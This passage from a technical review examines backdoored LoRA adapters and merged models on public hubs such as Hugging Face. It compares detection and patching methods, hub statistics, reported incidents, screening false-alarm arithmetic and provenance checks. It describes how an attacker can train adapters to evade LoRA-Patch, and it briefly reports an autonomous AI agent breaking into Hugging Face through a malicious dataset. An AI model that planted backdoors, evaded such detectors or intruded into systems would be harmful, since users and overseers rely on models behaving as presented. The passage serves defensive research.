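| Mistral-7B | 78.2% → 50.1% | 59.7% → 57.4% |

On Llama-3-8B, building the patch took about 15 seconds and 23 gigabytes of graphics memory. The patch changed maths accuracy by less than two points on clean adapters, so users could apply it as a precaution. But maths scores don't show whether the patched model has started to refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

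Attack success of 39% is still high, and the patch did worse on adapters trained for commonsense questions, where it reduced attack success from 75% to 60% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 79% to 71% on Mistral. The choice of harmless prompts may explain part of the weakness. The main tests used maths questions, but when Huo and colleagues used general instructions instead, average attack success on Llama-3-8B fell to 23% and maths accuracy was slightly better. General instructions are also easier to obtain, because the defender doesn't need data for the adapter's task.

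An attacker who knows about LoRA-Patch can weaken it by training the adapter to keep the base model's refusal direction. The patch cut average attack success from 79% to 35% on ordinary backdoored adapters, but only from 79% to 62% on adapters trained this way. These adapters were about as good at maths as the ordinary backdoored ones.

The refusal direction might also help detect backdoors. On Llama-3.1-8B, it changed more in all five backdoored adapters than in a clean one. With only one clean adapter, however, the clean one would show the smallest change by chance one time in six. The measure would also miss backdoors unrelated to refusals, such as one that recommends a brand.

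### Combining weights and behaviour

These methods need different things from the defender:

| Method | Guess at the trigger | Data | Other adapters or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe phrases | Yes | Task inputs with known answers | A few clean adapters, to set the threshold |
| LoRAScan | No | 40 ordinary prompts | None |
| Fine-mixing | No | Clean task data | Trusted base model |
| Norm clipping | No | Task tests, to choose the limit | Trusted base model |
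| Safety-aware subspace merging | No | Unlabelled inputs for every task | Trusted base model |
| LoRA-Patch | No | Harmful and harmless prompts | Trusted base model |

LoRAScan needs no separate reference model, but it does assume that the base model under the adapter is clean.

Lelle combined weights and behaviour by flagging an adapter if either its behavioural gap or the spread of its weight norms exceeded the threshold for that measure. On the 1.5B model, the weight statistic caught all six poisoned adapters that at least one behavioural statistic had missed when the test did not include a related phrase. On the 7B model, where the weight statistics had failed, the combination was no better than the behavioural test alone.

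Flagging an adapter when it exceeds the threshold on either test also raises the false alarm rate. Each threshold is based on only four clean adapters, so the next clean one has a 1 in 5 chance of exceeding a given threshold and between a 20% and 40% chance of exceeding at least one.

Requiring both tests to flag an adapter reduces false alarms but misses more poisoned adapters than accepting a flag from either. Suppose a weight test flags 90% of poisoned adapters and 10% of clean ones, and a behavioural test flags 90% and 1%. If their errors are independent, accepting a flag from either test catches 99% of poisoned adapters but raises 10,900 false alarms per 100,000 clean ones. Requiring both flags catches 81% and raises 100 false alarms. In practice, their errors probably overlap because weak poisoning tends to be hard for both tests to detect. Lelle's two scores had a rank correlation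 of 0.74.

Requiring agreement also saves compute when scanning many files. Lelle's weight statistic takes less than a second on an ordinary processor, while trying 21 phrases on 60 injections means running the model 1,260 times. A scanner could check every adapter's weights and run only the suspicious adapters, but a backdoor that passes the weight check would then never reach the behavioural test.

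Weight differences can also supply phrases to test. Petrowitsch and colleagues extracted candidate triggers from them but couldn't tell from the weights alone whether a phrase activated anything. Adding each phrase before ordinary inputs and measuring the change would show whether it did. This would also reduce the main weakness of Lelle's detector, since the probe phrases would come from the suspect adapter instead of from guesses about what an attacker might choose.

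## What is known about public model hubs

Researchers made nearly all the files in these experiments themselves, so the results can't show how common backdoors are among the files people download. Hugging Face, the largest public hub, had 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the hub's own report. About 86% of them had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, and 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

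### Adapters, fine-tunes and merges

There seems to be no exact current count of adapters, but the number has grown quickly. Sun and colleagues reported more than 10,000 in January 2024. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) cites a later snapshot containing 156,438 adapter repositories. By February 2026 there were "hundreds of thousands", according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026).

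Counts of derivatives (models made from other models) depend on the definition. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, while Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Many files on the hub are conversions to GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Hugging Face found 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Alibaba's Qwen team had published 54. These conversions often store the weights at lower precision, and lowering the precision was enough to activate the SMOKE backdoor in one Llama ingredient.

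Chen and colleagues, who developed SMOKE, count more than 160 merges derived from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This model is only one of hundreds of base models in the Qwen family, and the count excludes private merges.

*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* gives the most detailed account of public adapters. Its census on 24 November 2026 found 8,530 adapter repositories for seven popular base models, 7,077 of them with a readable configuration file. The median rank was 16, and only 2.1% had a rank above 128. Three quarters modified all seven main matrices in each layer, four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. Only 9.5% modified just the query and value matrices. The language-model adapters in PADBench modified only attention matrices, so PEFTGuard's near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well it would work on adapters that modify all seven, the most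 common kind on the hub.

A hub could use its own adapters as a benign baseline if it assumed that nearly all of them were clean. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* collected 958 usable adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. If one in a thousand were poisoned, the collection would contain about one, too few to distort most statistics. A bigger problem is that public adapters aren't independent samples. In the census, ten publishers accounted for 32% of the adapters, and some files were checkpoints from the same training run. Near-copies would make clean adapters look more alike than they are.

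Public adapters vary a great deal in the size of their weight changes. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, measured the total norms of four working public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which ranged from 1.1 to 16.6. A fifth, advertised for coding, had a norm of 0.02 and almost no effect. A sixth, trained for Llama 3 instead of 3.1, had a norm of 46. Adding the sixth to a merge of the four working adapters cut the merged model's maths score from 61.5% to 38.1%. An unusual weight difference or a poorly performing merge may therefore result from carelessness rather than a backdoor.

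Aharon and colleagues also took 80 adapters from Hugging Face search results for two base models and found that only six had the right base and a norm of at least 1. Most of the other 74 were made for a different version of the base model and may work well on that version.

Long chains of derivation cause another problem for weight comparison. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found large family trees of fine-tunes. If a child model inherits a backdoor from its parent, subtracting the parent's weights from the child's hides the backdoor. The defender has to compare the child with an ancestor they trust, and the weight difference then includes every change since that ancestor.

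### How many publishers release their data

Chen and colleagues, whose attack altered published adapters, surveyed 311 LoRA models to see how many had public training data:

| Training data | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully private | 221 | 71% |
| Semi-public | 55 | 18% |
| Fully public | 35 | 11% |

"Semi-public" models used modified versions of public datasets, but their publishers hadn't released the code that made the modifications. The first two groups make up the 89% that Chen and colleagues report. Their introduction describes the 89% differently, as adapters whose data is unreleased or that were "trained directly on publicly available datasets". The quoted part contradicts the table, because anyone could obtain an unmodified public dataset. The table's version makes more sense, and it means outsiders couldn't reconstruct the training data for about 89% of these adapters. The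 sample is tiny compared with the hub, so the share could differ elsewhere.

### Reported incidents

Some files presented as models on public hubs are malicious programs. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, May 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository containing files named like ordinary LoRA weights. Loading them ran commands that read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. The files used pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but it was still public when Ali reported it.

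Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) classes this kind of tampering as malware and distinguishes it from model poisoning, where the model has learned a harmful rule and the file contains only numbers. A malware scanner therefore can't detect the poisoning.

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that ran code on the company's servers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models. This was also an attack through code, but an intruder who could replace files might be able to plant a backdoor under a trusted publisher's name.

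The public has mostly heard about learned backdoors in language models through demonstrations. *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (Schneier, 2025) drew attention to BadSeek, an open model that its developer trained over a weekend to insert vulnerabilities into code. In November 2026, a conference run by OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advertised a live demonstration of a coding adapter that writes vulnerable code after a trigger word.

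Security companies sometimes describe demonstrations as if they were attacks. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites PoisonGPT as evidence that backdoors have already appeared "in the wild". PoisonGPT was a model that produced false statements, and its makers uploaded it to a public hub to show that this was possible. Verma and Patel's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* also refers to real-world incidents, but the cases it analyses are demonstrations.

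None of these accounts describes a fine-tune, adapter or merge in which a malicious publisher hid a learned backdoor behind a genuine task, and no confirmed case seems to be publicly known. Even finding a working trigger might not show that the publisher was malicious, because some publishers plant harmless triggers as fingerprints so that they can later prove a copy of the model is theirs.

The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare. A malicious program leaves traces that scanners can recognise, such as network connections, but a user who encountered a learned backdoor would see a misclassified prompt or a bad line of code and would probably take it for an ordinary mistake. If each backdoor independently had a 1% chance of leading to a public report, a hub with 100 of them would have a 37% chance of producing no reports (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

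A systematic search would be better evidence, but it would have to be large. If someone checked 1,000 randomly chosen adapters with a detector that catches half of all backdoors and found none, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of poisoned adapters would still be 0.6%, or more than 900 of the 156,438 adapters in the snapshot.

On the other hand, learned backdoors may really be rare. Many attackers may prefer malicious code, which is simpler and can steal passwords as soon as someone loads the model file. A learned backdoor helps an attacker only if someone deploys the model and the trigger then reaches it.

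### What hubs check and what guidance recommends

The flag on the files Ali reported suggests that Hugging Face scans for dangerous code. Microsoft also offers malware scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry, its model platform. In the SMOKE paper, Chen and colleagues imagine a platform that runs a backdoor detector on every upload, but there is little public evidence that any major hub does this routinely.

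Microsoft has developed a scanner that might make it practical to check public model hubs for backdoors. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, so the scanner prompts a model with the special markers that structure a chat, collects the output, and looks for fragments that affect the model the way a trigger would. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including LoRA fine-tunes, and reports a low false positive rate. But Microsoft planted the backdoors itself, and the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. Backdoors that lead to many different pieces of insecure code are harder to find.

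*How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* examined 62 systems for running many adapters on one base model and found that none dealt with admitting untrusted adapters.

OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language model applications has separate entries for supply chains and for data and model poisoning. The 2025 supply-chain entry includes malicious LoRA adapters and shared merging services among the risks. OWASP recommends using models from verifiable sources, checking signatures and file hashes, and testing third-party models for tampering. Signatures and hashes help against altered copies, but of these measures only testing could reveal a backdoor added by the original publisher.

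Before merging, Aharon and colleagues suggest checking that each adapter's declared base exactly matches the model it will be added to, and that the adapter's norm isn't close to zero. These checks catch common mistakes, but Aharon and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoored adapter could pass both. Chen and colleagues recommend security audits before and after merging.

### Screening a hub

A hub that screened every upload would check many more clean files than poisoned ones, so even with a small false positive rate, false alarms could outnumber real detections. The detector that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters for each base model, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

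Suppose a hub scans 10,000 adapters, ten of them poisoned, and the detector catches all ten. At a false positive rate of 5.8%, it also flags about 579 of the 9,990 clean ones:

share of alarms that are true = 10 / (10 + 579) ≈ 1.7%

Lower false positive rates help a lot, but establishing them takes many more clean adapters:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Clean adapters to pass without error |
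|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 579 | 1.7% | 50 |
| 1% | 100 | 9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 50% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 91% | about 30,000 |

The last column gives the number of clean adapters that a detector would have to check without a false alarm to rule out a higher false positive rate at 95% confidence. These adapters would also have to resemble those on the hub, with the same variety of tasks, ranks and modified matrices. The figure of ten poisoned adapters is invented, since nobody knows the true number. With 100 poisoned adapters and a false positive rate of 5.8%, 15% of alarms would point to poisoned adapters.

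Even if most alarms were false, a hub might be able to manage them if it used them only to choose files for closer study. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, puts the number of new Qwen derivatives at 180 to 210 a day. A 5.8% false positive rate would produce 10 to 12 false alarms a day, and a 1% rate about two. Staff could test that many files further, but it would be unfair to remove them or label them malicious because of the first alarm alone.

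The hub could also check the most popular files first. In the November census, the top 10% of adapters received 51% of the previous month's downloads, so checking about 700 adapters would have covered half of them. This would do little against an attacker targeting one particular company, who needs only one download.

### What provenance could add

Provenance is evidence of how a file was made. It could make weight comparison much easier, because the defender would no longer have to guess what a clean version looks like.

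If a publisher releases its training data, anyone can search it for poisoned examples. In a dataset like Lelle's, with 25 poisoned examples among 571, the repeated trigger phrase and wrong labels would be fairly easy to spot. A topic trigger would be harder to find. Searching the data is most useful against data poisoning, where the publisher is honest. A malicious publisher can leave the poisoned examples out of the release.

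Reproducible training would expose that omission. The publisher releases the data, code, settings and random seed, and someone else repeats the training. If the result matches the published file exactly, those materials can produce that file. If the publisher left out poisoned examples, the repeat run produces a clean version of the same model, which defenders normally lack.

Training on graphics processors may not give the same numbers twice, even with the same seed. The defender would then need several repeat runs to measure how much they differ from each other, and whether the published file differs from them by more. These differences are probably much smaller than those between runs with different seeds, which caused serious problems for Lelle's statistics. But a perfect match doesn't prove that the data were clean, because if the released dataset contains the poisoned examples, the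 repeat run will reproduce the backdoor too.

A signed training record is a cryptographically signed statement of which data, code and base model produced a file. The signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the statement and that nobody has changed it since. If the record includes the file's hash, users can also detect an altered copy, which would help against attackers who republish other people's adapters. But a malicious publisher can sign a false record. The signature is stronger evidence if it comes from an independent service that ran the training, because users then have to trust the service instead of the publisher. Even so, an honest service could train on poisoned data and sign an accurate record of it.

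Merges are much easier to verify than training runs. If the publisher names the exact ingredients, the method and the coefficients, anyone can repeat the arithmetic without training data and compare the result with the published model. If the method drops entries at random, as DARE does, they also need the seed. A match would show that the publisher added nothing beyond the listed ingredients. Each ingredient's provenance would still need checking, and the merged model would still need testing.
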